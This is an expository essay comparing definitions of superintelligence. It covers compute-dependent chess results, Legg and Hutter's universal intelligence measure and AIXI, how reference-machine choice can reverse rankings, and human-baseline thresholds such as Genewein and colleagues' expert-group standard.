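# Defining superintelligence relative to the agent tested and its resource bounds

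## Agents, opponents and limits on computation

Superintelligence is intelligence far above some standard of comparison, most often the human one. The term is used in philosophy, in the mathematical theory of artificial intelligence and in debates about what AI companies may soon build, but writers in these fields disagree about the standard. Some place every possible agent on a single scale. Others compare machines with people, or one machine with another, or only machines with the same amount of time, memory and program code. A program's performance depends on how much computation it may use, so two people who test the same program under different limits can reach opposite conclusions about it.

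A chess program might lose to a rival when given one second per move and beat it when given a minute, even though the rival's program and resources stay the same. Someone who watched only one of the matches might call its winner the superior intelligence. Was the rival ever superintelligent, and if so, relative to what?

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, reports a measured case of nearly this kind. Braun trained a chess program by having it play against itself, then matched it against version 13 of the leading chess engine Stockfish, limited to 50,000 nodes (roughly, positions examined) per move. With 1,000 searches per move, Braun's program won 21 games, drew 48 and lost 31. With 10,000, it won 45, drew 40 and lost 15. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, its score per game rose from 0.45 to 0.65. The standard error on each score is about 0.036, so the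 first result is compatible with two equal players, but the difference of 0.20 between the matches is too large to attribute to chance. The program also ran four searches in parallel in the second match and one at a time in the first, so the number of searches was not the only thing that changed.

Stockfish with 50,000 nodes a move would probably defeat almost any human player. It was at least as strong as Braun's program at 1,000 searches and clearly weaker than the same program at 10,000, so whether it was superintelligent depends on the comparison. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, notes that performance in a multiplayer game generally depends on the opponent. This is why chess uses Elo ratings. They predict the result of a match from the difference between the two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction.

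Playing strength depends heavily on computation. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which traces chess programs from 1957 to 2019, associates ten times the computing power with about 242 more Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, a player with that advantage scores about 80 per cent. Programmers also wrote better programs over that period, so hardware may not account for the whole gain, but the team behind IBM's Deep Blue had estimated a similar 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed alone. In Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, Jones found that an agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time.

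### Agents and environments

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A chess program is an agent whose actions are its moves, and its environment is the board, the rules and the opponent. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened so far. For example, "always copy the opponent's last move" is a policy. A reward is a number that measures how good the agent's situation is, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one.

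Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate these ideas with a small game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads before the coins settle. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, and the environment is the system that tosses the coins and pays out. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head is right half the time and earns an average of 50 cents a round, against 25 cents for a player who always guesses two. If the coins are biased, a better policy is to count the heads over time and adjust the guess.

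The value of a policy is its expected total reward in a given environment. In the coin game, guessing one head for ten rounds has a value of five dollars. Even in a fixed environment, the ranking of two agents can depend on how many cycles are counted. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, and another that spends 80 cycles exploring, earning an average of 0.2 per cycle, before it finds a way to earn 1.0. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640, and by cycle 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900.

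An opponent can be part of the environment, as in Hutter's treatment of strategic games, where the environment is itself a player, often a complicated one. In his formal model, the agent and the environment are both computer programs that exchange messages, and neither can read the other's working memory. The agent tested (A) is the one whose performance is being measured, and the opponent (O) is the agent that A plays against or has to match. Stockfish 13 at 50,000 nodes a move was a fixed opponent in Braun's two matches because its program and resources stayed the same while the resources of the agent tested increased.

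### Program length and the reference machine

Several definitions of intelligence use the length of computer programs to measure how complex an environment is. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. In Legg and Hutter's example, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long string of random coin tosses usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

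Program length depends on the language, so the definition has to fix a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. If one machine has a built-in command for repetition and another lacks it, the program for the trillion zeros will be a little longer on the second. The definition is K(x) = min{ℓ(p) : U(p) = x}, where U is the reference machine, p a program and ℓ(p) its length. Changing the machine can increase K(x) by at most the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one, and this length is the same for every x. Legg and Hutter expect it to be small for reasonable machines, although the mathematics also allows unreasonable ones. No program can compute K in general; one can only approximate it.

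### Bounds and budgets

The time bound, t, is the maximum number of computation steps an agent may take in each cycle of action and observation. A chess program that must move after a billion processor instructions has a time bound of a billion. The length bound, l, is the maximum length of the agent's program in bits. A program that carries a library of a million opening positions needs a larger l than one that works out every opening afresh. Where the bounds matter, A(t,l) stands for the agent tested under those bounds. The same code with a different t is measured as a different agent. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, includes an exercise on this, in which students run a tournament between two copies of one small chess program, then halve the second copy's thinking time and see how its rating changes.

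Time and length are only partly interchangeable. Braun also trained a smaller version of the chess program, whose neural network has about 470,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 6.32 million in the full version. The smaller version reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches a move, while the full version reached about 2,925 with 1,000. A hundred times as many searches roughly made up for the smaller network, but each search took less computation, so the smaller version used less than a hundred times as much computation per move.

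A budget is everything that a test allows, including time, memory, program length, money, the number of attempts and any tools. Braun's final training run, for instance, cost \$43.20 in computer rental, not counting the cost of developing the method. Training counts towards the budget because it can substitute for thinking time. Jones found that in Hex, a program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength. A limit on seconds per move is therefore a poor measure of the total computation behind a result.

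Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, describe two ways to account for resources in a measure of intelligence. A tester can let the agent use as much time as it likes and adjust its reward for the time used, or can set a limit and count only the reward earned within it. They reject the first method as seriously flawed because an agent that acts at random but extremely fast would have its small reward multiplied by a huge number. A fixed limit avoids this problem, and they want it set in units that do not depend on the hardware, such as processor instructions. Braun counts searches for the same reason, since a program on a faster computer finishes sooner but gets no extra searches.

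### Beating an opponent, and matching pennies

A weak player sometimes wins a single game, so beating an opponent means earning an average reward above the game's break-even value over repeated play. The break-even value is what each side would average if neither had an advantage. It was 0.5 in Braun's matches, because the two sides played each of 50 openings twice, swapping colours in between. By this standard, the program beat Stockfish at 10,000 searches but not at 1,000.

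Chess is too complicated for proofs about what any possible program could do, so theorists often turn to a much simpler game called matching pennies. Each of two players secretly chooses a bit, 0 or 1. The first player wins if the bits are equal, and the second wins if they differ. Brand and Dowe (2016), in *The IMP game*, call the first player the pursuer, because it wins by copying, and the second the evader. They study the game repeated forever. After each round both players learn whether the bits matched, so a deterministic player can work out all of its opponent's past bits by recomputing its own.

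A player's payoff is the share of rounds it wins in the long run, if that share settles on a value. If it doesn't, Brand and Dowe use the midpoint between the lowest and highest levels to which the share keeps returning. For example, if a player wins one round, loses the next two, wins the next four, loses the next eight and so on, its share keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds, so its payoff is one-half.

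If both players toss fair coins, each wins half the rounds, and neither can do better by changing its strategy while the other keeps tossing. The break-even value is therefore one-half. If the evader instead plays 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, a pursuer that detects the alternation can win every round from then on, for a payoff of 1. Deterministic programs resemble this evader because they cannot toss coins. No program can generate most infinite sequences of bits, since there are uncountably many such sequences and only countably many programs. Whether the players have access to true randomness is therefore an important part of the rules.

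### What a definition may name

A definition of superintelligence may specify which agent is compared with A. An IQ score does this implicitly because, as Legg and Hutter point out, it always places a person relative to some larger group. The definition may also specify the environments in which the agents are compared. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess were changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. One environment is never enough for this comparison, according to a proof in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). In a deterministic environment, for example, a program that replays a clever agent's actions from a stored list will collect the same reward without having any of the agent's ability.

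Finally, the definition may state the computation budgets for A and for whatever A has to outdo. Many definitions leave these out. Schaul and colleagues note that Legg and Hutter's measure gives the same score to two agents that act identically, even if one needs infinitely more computation to choose its actions. An indexed definition specifies the agent used for comparison, the environments and the budgets. In the chess case, it would specify Stockfish 13, chess from Braun's 50 openings, and budgets of 50,000 nodes against 10,000 searches.

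Whether an adversary counts as an opponent or as part of the environment is partly a matter of convention. Schaul and colleagues treat a fixed adversary such as Deep Blue as part of the game, so its program length and computing time add to the game's complexity. They call a measure on such single-agent games absolute, and reserve "relative" for games in which several agents under test play against each other. The same victory over Deep Blue could therefore count as a high score in one environment or as a win against one opponent.

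Four positions on superintelligence differ in which of these things they name.

- On one universal scale, an agent is superintelligent if it scores high enough on a measure that covers all computable environments, such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) describes as running from zero to one with a theoretical agent called AIXI at the top.
- On the comparison with people, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition uses and which *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) applies to a program with finite computing power, an agent is superintelligent if it far outperforms humans.
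- Superintelligence can also be a relation between two agents, so that A is superintelligent relative to one opponent and perhaps not relative to another.
- On the resource-bounded view, an agent is superintelligent if it performs far better than others can within the same limits on time, memory and program length, an idea related to Hutter's AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI with bounds t and l.

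## Superintelligence as a position on one universal scale

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of machine intelligence that, unlike an IQ score, does not depend on who else takes the test. They expected relative scoring to fail for machines because one machine might outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and the average would move whenever someone built a better one. They also wanted a measure that favours no species or culture, so they based it on computation instead of puzzles that people find hard.

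Legg and Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula expresses each part of this definition mathematically.

### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of that environment on the chosen reference machine. The formula multiplies each V(π, μ) by a weight, 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of complexity, and adds up the results over all environments in E.

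An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probabilities of its responses. A series of fair coin tosses qualifies, even though no program can predict the tosses. The cap on total reward keeps the sum finite. It also spares Legg and Hutter from choosing how much to discount later rewards, because each environment already determines how much reward is available early and late.

There are infinitely many environments, so the formula cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. When an IQ test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. People who answer 10 are, knowingly or not, applying Occam's razor by choosing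 the simpler rule.

This principle can lead a sensible agent to disaster. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who asks "Yes or no?" about each of twenty \$10 notes. The player wins a note by answering "yes" and loses it by answering "no". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will always answer "yes", but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might survive by luck. The formula includes environments like this, but it gives more weight to simpler ones in which "yes" always wins the note.

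Legg and Hutter checked the formula on a few agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. A better one records the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the action with the best record. This agent outscores the chess computer Deep Blue, which can only play chess and so gets little reward in most environments. An agent that also remembers its previous actions scores higher still, since it can succeed in an environment that rewards the agent only for alternating between two actions.

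### AIXI at the top of the scale

Suppose someone draws an environment at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and puts an agent in it without telling the agent which environment it is. Apart from a constant factor, Υ is the agent's expected reward, so the agent with the highest universal intelligence is the one with the highest expected reward under this random draw.

Hutter's AIXI is defined so that no agent can have a higher expected total reward in the lottery. It starts with the weights as its probabilities for the environments it might be in. After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, raising them for environments that fit what happened and lowering them for the others. It then considers every possible sequence of future events and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

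Other agents can still do better than AIXI in particular environments. If one environment gives reward only for starting with "left" and another only for starting with "right", AIXI will miss the reward in one of them, and an agent that always starts the other way will get it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, also states that AIXI has the highest expected reward on the weighted average, not in each environment.

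No computer can run AIXI, since no program can compute K, but a finite program can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. Beyond some number of cycles, the remaining rewards hardly affect the score, so a program that stores AIXI's action for every possible history up to that point, and does anything afterwards, will score almost the same as AIXI. The list of actions would be extremely long, and nobody has a way to compile it, but a program's length does not lower its universal intelligence.

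### Why the definition leaves out time and memory

Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition, calling such an addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them, so the definition does not need to mention them. If the limits are avoidable, someone might discover a far more powerful kind of computation, and it would be odd to say the resulting machines were not intelligent just because they used too much of it. Legg and Hutter also point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

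They apply the same reasoning to the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which passes for intelligent by looking up its answers in a gigantic table. If such a machine succeeded in a huge range of environments, they would count it as intelligent however wasteful it was. They consider efficiency an important but separate goal for AI research. The only kind of efficiency that raises an agent's score under the formula is learning from few observations, because a slow learner misses early rewards.

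The rat example is persuasive as a point about ordinary language, but the claim that limits are superfluous is weaker. Every real machine has some limit, but the limits differ, and a score that leaves them out doesn't distinguish a better method from a bigger computer. On the universal scale, Braun's chess program at 1,000 searches per move and the same program at 10,000 are two agents with two scores. Resource-sensitive measures are meant to help explain the difference between those scores.

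### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Consider a toy case with only three environments and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A's universal intelligence is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B's is 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1125 = 0.5625, so B is more intelligent.

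Now suppose the third environment is a maze, and the reference machine has a built-in instruction for drawing mazes. On a machine without this instruction, the shortest program for the maze might take 5 bits instead of 3, which would lower the maze's weight from 1/8 to 1/32. A now scores about 0.506 and B about 0.478, so A is the more intelligent agent, although both agents behave as before in the same environments.

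Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. The length of the imitation program limits how much K can change, but K is an exponent in the formula, so even a small change in K can greatly change a weight. In the toy case, two bits changed a weight by a factor of four. An imitation program of 100 bits, about as much data as 13 characters of text, could change a weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or roughly 10^30.

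*Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that researchers who study the mathematics of program length usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, because they prove only theorems that hold for every choice. For instance, if someone changes the machine, a program that uses these weights to predict a computable sequence of bits will make at most a fixed number of additional errors, which stop mattering in a long enough sequence. A ranking by universal intelligence has no such long run in which the effect of changing the machine disappears.

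An agent's score also depends heavily on which environments have short programs. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the agent's performance on those at or below 100 bits almost completely determines its score.

### Leike and Hutter's results

AIXI also depends on the reference machine, because its initial probabilities are the scale's weights. Leike and Hutter show that for almost any behaviour, one can choose a reference machine that makes AIXI adopt it.

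For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves like one drawn at random with the ordinary probabilities as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent does anything else, it receives zero reward forever, which they call hell. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program and therefore a very high probability. They call the resulting probabilities a dogmatic prior.

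An AIXI built on that machine starts out almost certain that disobedience leads to hell. It never finds out otherwise, because the hell environment looks exactly like the ordinary lottery to an agent that obeys. Suppose the machine assigns the hell environment a probability of about 0.99 and the ordinary lottery about 0.01. The expected reward for deviating from the policy is then at most about 0.01. If obeying earns 0.3, AIXI will obey, even when another action would actually earn 0.9. It will deviate only if the expected reward for obeying drops to around 0.01.

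For example, a task might give a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If this threat is attached to a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI will score one-third, while random guessing would score one-half.

Leike and Hutter derive three results about universal intelligence:

- An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another.
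- If one fixes AIXI and chooses the measure instead, AIXI can score close to zero while the best agent scores close to one. It is enough to give a huge weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the maximum score on some machine.

Leike and Hutter also examine an older argument for AIXI that does not depend on weights. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. Any rival that does better somewhere must at some point act differently from the policy, and some environment rewards the policy's choice at that point and gives the rival no reward from then on.

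Some guarantees hold for any choice of universal Turing machine. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it may never learn about the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that adds deliberate exploration. Its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, again for any machine. But BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward or to be extremely dangerous, and an agent can meet the same standard by falling into a trap where the best action is obvious and the rewards are tiny. Leike and Hutter doubt that this standard is a good criterion for intelligence.

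*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that, contrary to what researchers had conjectured, AIXI will not eventually act optimally in every computable environment if its initial probabilities are chosen badly enough.

These proofs use reference machines that nobody would choose for any other purpose. They show that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine, but they do not show that two sensible machines would disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent. Much of the later debate has therefore been about what makes a machine sensible.

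### Can one choose a natural machine?

Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. This is plausible, but it requires a definition of "simple" that does not depend on the machine.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller shows how easily one can construct a bad machine. A designer can take a natural computer and build a second one that imitates it whenever the input begins with a 1. The second computer is universal, and the designer can choose what it does with every other input, which is half of all random inputs. Müller hoped to average over all computers, using a natural probability distribution that would give such machines little weight. He wanted to derive this distribution from how easily the computers imitate one another.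 According to Leike and Hutter, no such distribution exists.

One could instead require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter calculated how long these programs need to be for their own bad machines. For a dogmatic machine with the 1 per cent threshold above, the bad machine needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the good one. The length of the program that lets the good machine imitate the bad one depends mostly on the policy the bad machine enforces, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. The requirement would therefore allow some very bad machines. It also depends on already having a standard machine, although it was meant to settle that choice.

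Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, took a more practical approach by picking a simple machine and checking whether the results made sense. Their machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, plus an instruction they added for random choices. They generated random BF programs, treated each as an environment, and let several learning agents interact with it. A random program is more likely to be short than long, so this sampling applies the weights automatically. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also reversed the sign of the rewards in half of the environments, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

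With 100,000 cycles per environment, the agents ranked as expected. From lowest to highest score, they were a random agent, an agent that only tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard learning method), and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. With fewer cycles, MC-AIXI did relatively worse because its complicated model of the environment takes longer to learn, but the order of the others stayed the same. Legg and Veness then changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape, swapped the order of observation and reward, and raised the computation limit. The results were qualitatively the same.

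This is some evidence that the ranking is not extremely fragile. But all the variants were closely related to one machine, and Legg and Veness call the experiment a single data point. They also explain that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules. An agent that is good at logic and bad at lists might well rank differently under the two machines.

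Legg and Veness also say that AIXI would score well on any reference machine if it could first train on sample environments. Leike and Hutter's later result gives reason to doubt this. During training, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior would presumably keep following the policy built into that prior as long as the rewards were reasonably high, and would learn nothing about the actions it avoided.

### Narrower sets of environments

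Another response is to give up on testing agents in all computable environments. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, the agent continues sequences of letters generated by a very simple machine. Each question has one answer much simpler than the alternatives, and Legg and Hutter note that this makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine. However, the agent only predicts, so the test does not cover exploration or planning.

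Schaul and colleagues propose sampling games from a language for describing them, with more weight on games that have short descriptions and need little computation. *AI GameStore* (2026) moves further from Legg and Hutter by proposing to test machines on the games that people might conceivably design for one another, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. It objects that universal weights would mostly favor games that no human would ever build or enjoy.

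A narrower set of environments can make a test more relevant, but it does not necessarily fix bad initial probabilities. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike's 2016 thesis, extends the dogmatic prior to sets of environments that do not include the lottery. Leike and Hutter found that the same method works on almost any set of environments that respond to the agent's actions. They name one exception, a set in which no mistake is permanent and the agent looks further and further ahead.

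The choice of environments can also lead to strange results. Legg and Veness describe a test that used small random environments with three, six or nine states. Humans did no better on it than a simple form of Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments were random in a way that suits algorithms.

Some critics object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. Without it, the measure needs some other way to weight infinitely many environments.

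Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, goes further and argues that it makes no sense to ask how intelligent a program is in itself, because software does nothing until some hardware or interpreter runs it. On this view, Leike and Hutter's result is an example of a general mistake, which Bennett compares to Descartes's separation of mind and body. Bennett instead describes the agent as part of its environment, using a finite vocabulary of facts that are true or false of the world's states. Among the policies that fit the examples seen so far, the best learner picks the one compatible with the most possible outcomes, rather than the one with the shortest description. Bennett proves that no other rule of this kind learns more efficiently, and presents this as an objective upper bound on intelligence.

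The proof assumes that the vocabulary is fixed and that all tasks it can express are equally likely. A different vocabulary would express different tasks, so one must still choose a vocabulary, much as one must choose a reference machine. Bennett might reply that an agent's body determines the vocabulary, whereas nothing in the world determines the reference machine. Tying the vocabulary to the body helps when studying a particular agent, but makes it harder to place agents with different bodies on one scale.

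### What a score on the scale means

Once the reference machine is fixed, universal intelligence gives every agent a number, whether it is a thermostat, a chess program or a person. For any two agents, either one scores higher or they tie. The scale has no threshold above which an agent counts as superintelligent. Legg and Hutter use "super intelligent agent" for AIXI, but a definition that only AIXI satisfies would exclude every machine anyone could build.

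A cut-off such as 0.9 would have no fixed meaning, because the choice of machine also determines how the scores spread out. In an example from Leike and Hutter, a single environment carries 99.9 per cent of the weight, and the agent's first action there determines whether it receives reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever. Every deterministic agent therefore scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

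One could put the threshold at the human score, but nobody knows what that score is. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses.

A higher score does not guarantee winning a particular match either. The simple table-keeping agent has more universal intelligence than Deep Blue, but Deep Blue would easily beat it at chess. In the toy case with the 5-bit maze, A has the higher score, but B earns more in two of the three environments. If the second environment is a game against a fixed opponent where 0.5 is break-even, B wins with 0.8 and A loses with 0.2.

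Genewein and colleagues, aware of these limits, say that their use of the score "is not literal", and they never calculate it for any system. They use it to support their view that intelligence is a continuum with AIXI at the end, which lets them discuss progress towards superintelligence without a precise threshold. For their working definition of superintelligence, they compare machines with large groups of human experts.

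They also suggest choosing a reference machine that gives more weight to the environments people care about, if performance averaged over all computable worlds seems irrelevant to this one. Legg and Veness had similarly suggested a machine that resembles the structure of the real world. This would make the score more useful but less universal, because different people would choose different machines.

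Genewein and colleagues caution that AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, so its proper counterpart is a language model's architecture together with its training procedure, judged by total reward over a whole lifetime of learning. A model that has finished training should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. Even then, the trained model might win on a particular set of benchmarks. They say that AIXI is guaranteed to do better eventually as the tasks broaden toward the full set of computable environments, although by Leike and Hutter's results this holds only if AIXI and the score use the same reference machine. Braun's finished chess program, which played Stockfish, is likewise a different agent from the procedure that learned chess for \$43.20, and only the procedure should be compared with AIXI.

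## Superintelligence as outperforming people

Most definitions of superintelligence use people as the standard, but they differ on which people. A machine can outperform a typical person at some task without matching the best specialist, or outperform any specialist without matching a research institute.

### One person, the best person or a group

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with the best individual at each activity, so it would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best composer at composing. Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is also an intellectual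 activity, and that those machines could design better ones still.

Good's argument has a gap. Large teams design computers, using tools that other people built. A machine that surpasses each member of such a team might still do worse than the whole team, and then it could not improve on its own design. To be sure of the conclusion, one has to compare the machine with the team.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, uses the word for any mind that far outdoes "the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. "Humans" could mean typical people, the best people or humanity working together. Wikipedia has described the standard as the brightest and most gifted human minds, which is close to Good's standard. Bostrom also describes a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller intellects,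 whose performance in many very general domains vastly outstrips "that of any current cognitive system", according to a quotation on the EA Forum. That comparison is with systems that existed in 2014, presumably including companies and universities.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems against adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A Level 2 system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, while Level 3 corresponds to the 90th percentile and Level 4 to the 99th. Level 5 ("superhuman" or "artificial superintelligence") means outperforming 100 per cent of skilled people, according to a summary titled *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence*. This again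 compares the system with the best individual at each task. However, a small lead is enough, and a general system only has to perform at a given level on most tasks to be rated at it.

Requiring a large lead in every task would also be a problem, because some tasks have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player cannot beat a careful opponent. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, therefore requires only optimal performance in such cases, and a significant lead over all humans everywhere else. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* requires a superhuman program to outperform a single representative human player in at least one game and do no worse in any other. Because the meaning of "superhuman" may be unclear in games where both players can gain or lose together, human experts must also judge the program's strategy to be no worse than average, which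 makes the definition partly subjective.

Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with large groups of experts. They judge a group by the best result that well-coordinated people recruited from all of humanity could achieve, either by working together or by leaving the task to their best member. If a committee writes worse poems together than its best poet writes alone, the poet's work counts as the group's result. Genewein and colleagues chose this demanding standard partly because one AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it is hard to say whether that is one worker or an organisation.

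They also consider a machine that performs at expert level in every field, but no higher. It would have a wider range than any person, since nobody is an expert in everything, yet it would not outdo any specialist at their own work. They concede that this is arguably a form of superintelligence, but it does not meet their own definition or Good's.

### The threshold in detail

Genewein and colleagues illustrate what they mean with a hypothetical group. A superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and culture available in 2010, and it should do the work perhaps ten times faster. Genewein and colleagues explain only some of these choices, but readers can infer the purpose of each.

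Tens of thousands of people is roughly the size of a research field or a large corporation. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 years of work over the decade. Genewein and colleagues want superintelligence to be a clear step beyond human level, and a few dozen copies of a human-level system might be enough to outperform a group of five. The exact number matters little to them, and in their summary they write of thousands of experts instead of tens of thousands. The word "reliably" excludes a machine that wins once by luck.

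Real organisations waste effort on duplicated work and internal rivalry, but the imaginary experts are well coordinated, so a machine cannot qualify as superintelligent just because human institutions are badly run. The experts also concentrate on one problem, so the machine gains no advantage from people having to divide their attention. It has to beat such a group on virtually every task, and each task would presumably get its own specialists.

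Ten years gives the group time to learn, run experiments and recover from mistakes. In a one-hour contest, a machine might win by recalling facts and writing quickly, even if a research group would overtake it within a month. The time also has to be limited, because with unlimited time people could invent almost any tool they needed.

In 2010, experts had fast computers, the internet and a huge scientific literature, but nothing like the AI systems of 2026. Genewein and colleagues do not say why they chose 2010. It is two years before AlexNet, the image-recognition network they use as an early benchmark when discussing how much more efficient algorithms have become.

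Under the speed requirement, the machine would have to do in about a year what takes the group a decade. Without it, a machine that took ten years to do slightly better than the group would qualify, though people could have got almost the same result in the same time. But speed is a different kind of ability from the others. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, leaves speed off its list of cognitive faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network speed. With a speed requirement, the same program could be superintelligent on one computer and not on a slower one.

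All the other limits apply to the people. Genewein and colleagues set no limit on the machine's computing power, electricity or money, or on what it may have learned in training. The lack of a limit on training can make the test unfair when the people have to start from 2010. If the task is to prove a theorem first proved in 2015, the experts have to find a proof, while the machine may have read one. A fair test would use problems that nobody had solved when the machine's training ended, or keep everything written after 2010 out of its training data.

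### The moving baseline

People become more capable as their tools improve. If superintelligence means outperforming people who can use whatever tools they have at the time, a machine could stop qualifying after a few years without having changed.

Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the people in the comparison may use anything they can invent. They could then build a superintelligence and have it solve any hard task they face. No machine, however capable, could outperform them, so none would count as superintelligent. A similar problem arises if people may use the machine being tested, since they can hand in its answers as their own.

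Let H(y, n, d) be the best result that n experts can achieve on a task in d years, starting with the technology of year y. If y is always the current year, H rises as technology improves. DeepMind's threshold sets y to 2010, n to some tens of thousands and d to 10. H is then fixed for each task, so inventions made after the machine's test do not affect the result.

Both the date and the time limit are necessary. With the technology of 2010 but unlimited time, the group could reinvent everything that came later and then build a superintelligence. If the group had ten years but could use current technology, it might start with a nearly finished superintelligence.

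This solution assumes that the group could not have built a superintelligence within ten years of 2010. Genewein and colleagues state this without arguing for it. The assumption has some historical support, because the world's AI researchers had not built one by 2020, but they were not one well-coordinated group with a single goal. The assumption also limits how demanding the threshold can become. It would be much less plausible for a million experts with fifty years, and the regress might return.

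Freezing the baseline also has a drawback. A company whose staff use the AI tools of 2040 might beat the group from 2010 at virtually everything, and do it ten times faster. The company would then be superintelligent by the same threshold, even if its staff were no more talented than their predecessors. This need not be absurd, since AISafety.info points out that a human being with enough technological augmentation could be superintelligent. But in 2040, people will probably want to know how a machine compares with that company, which the frozen threshold does not measure.

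### Would people still add anything?

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which does not require specifying a date. Under this definition, a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does in partnership with a large group of people. The regress cannot start because these people already have the system among their tools.

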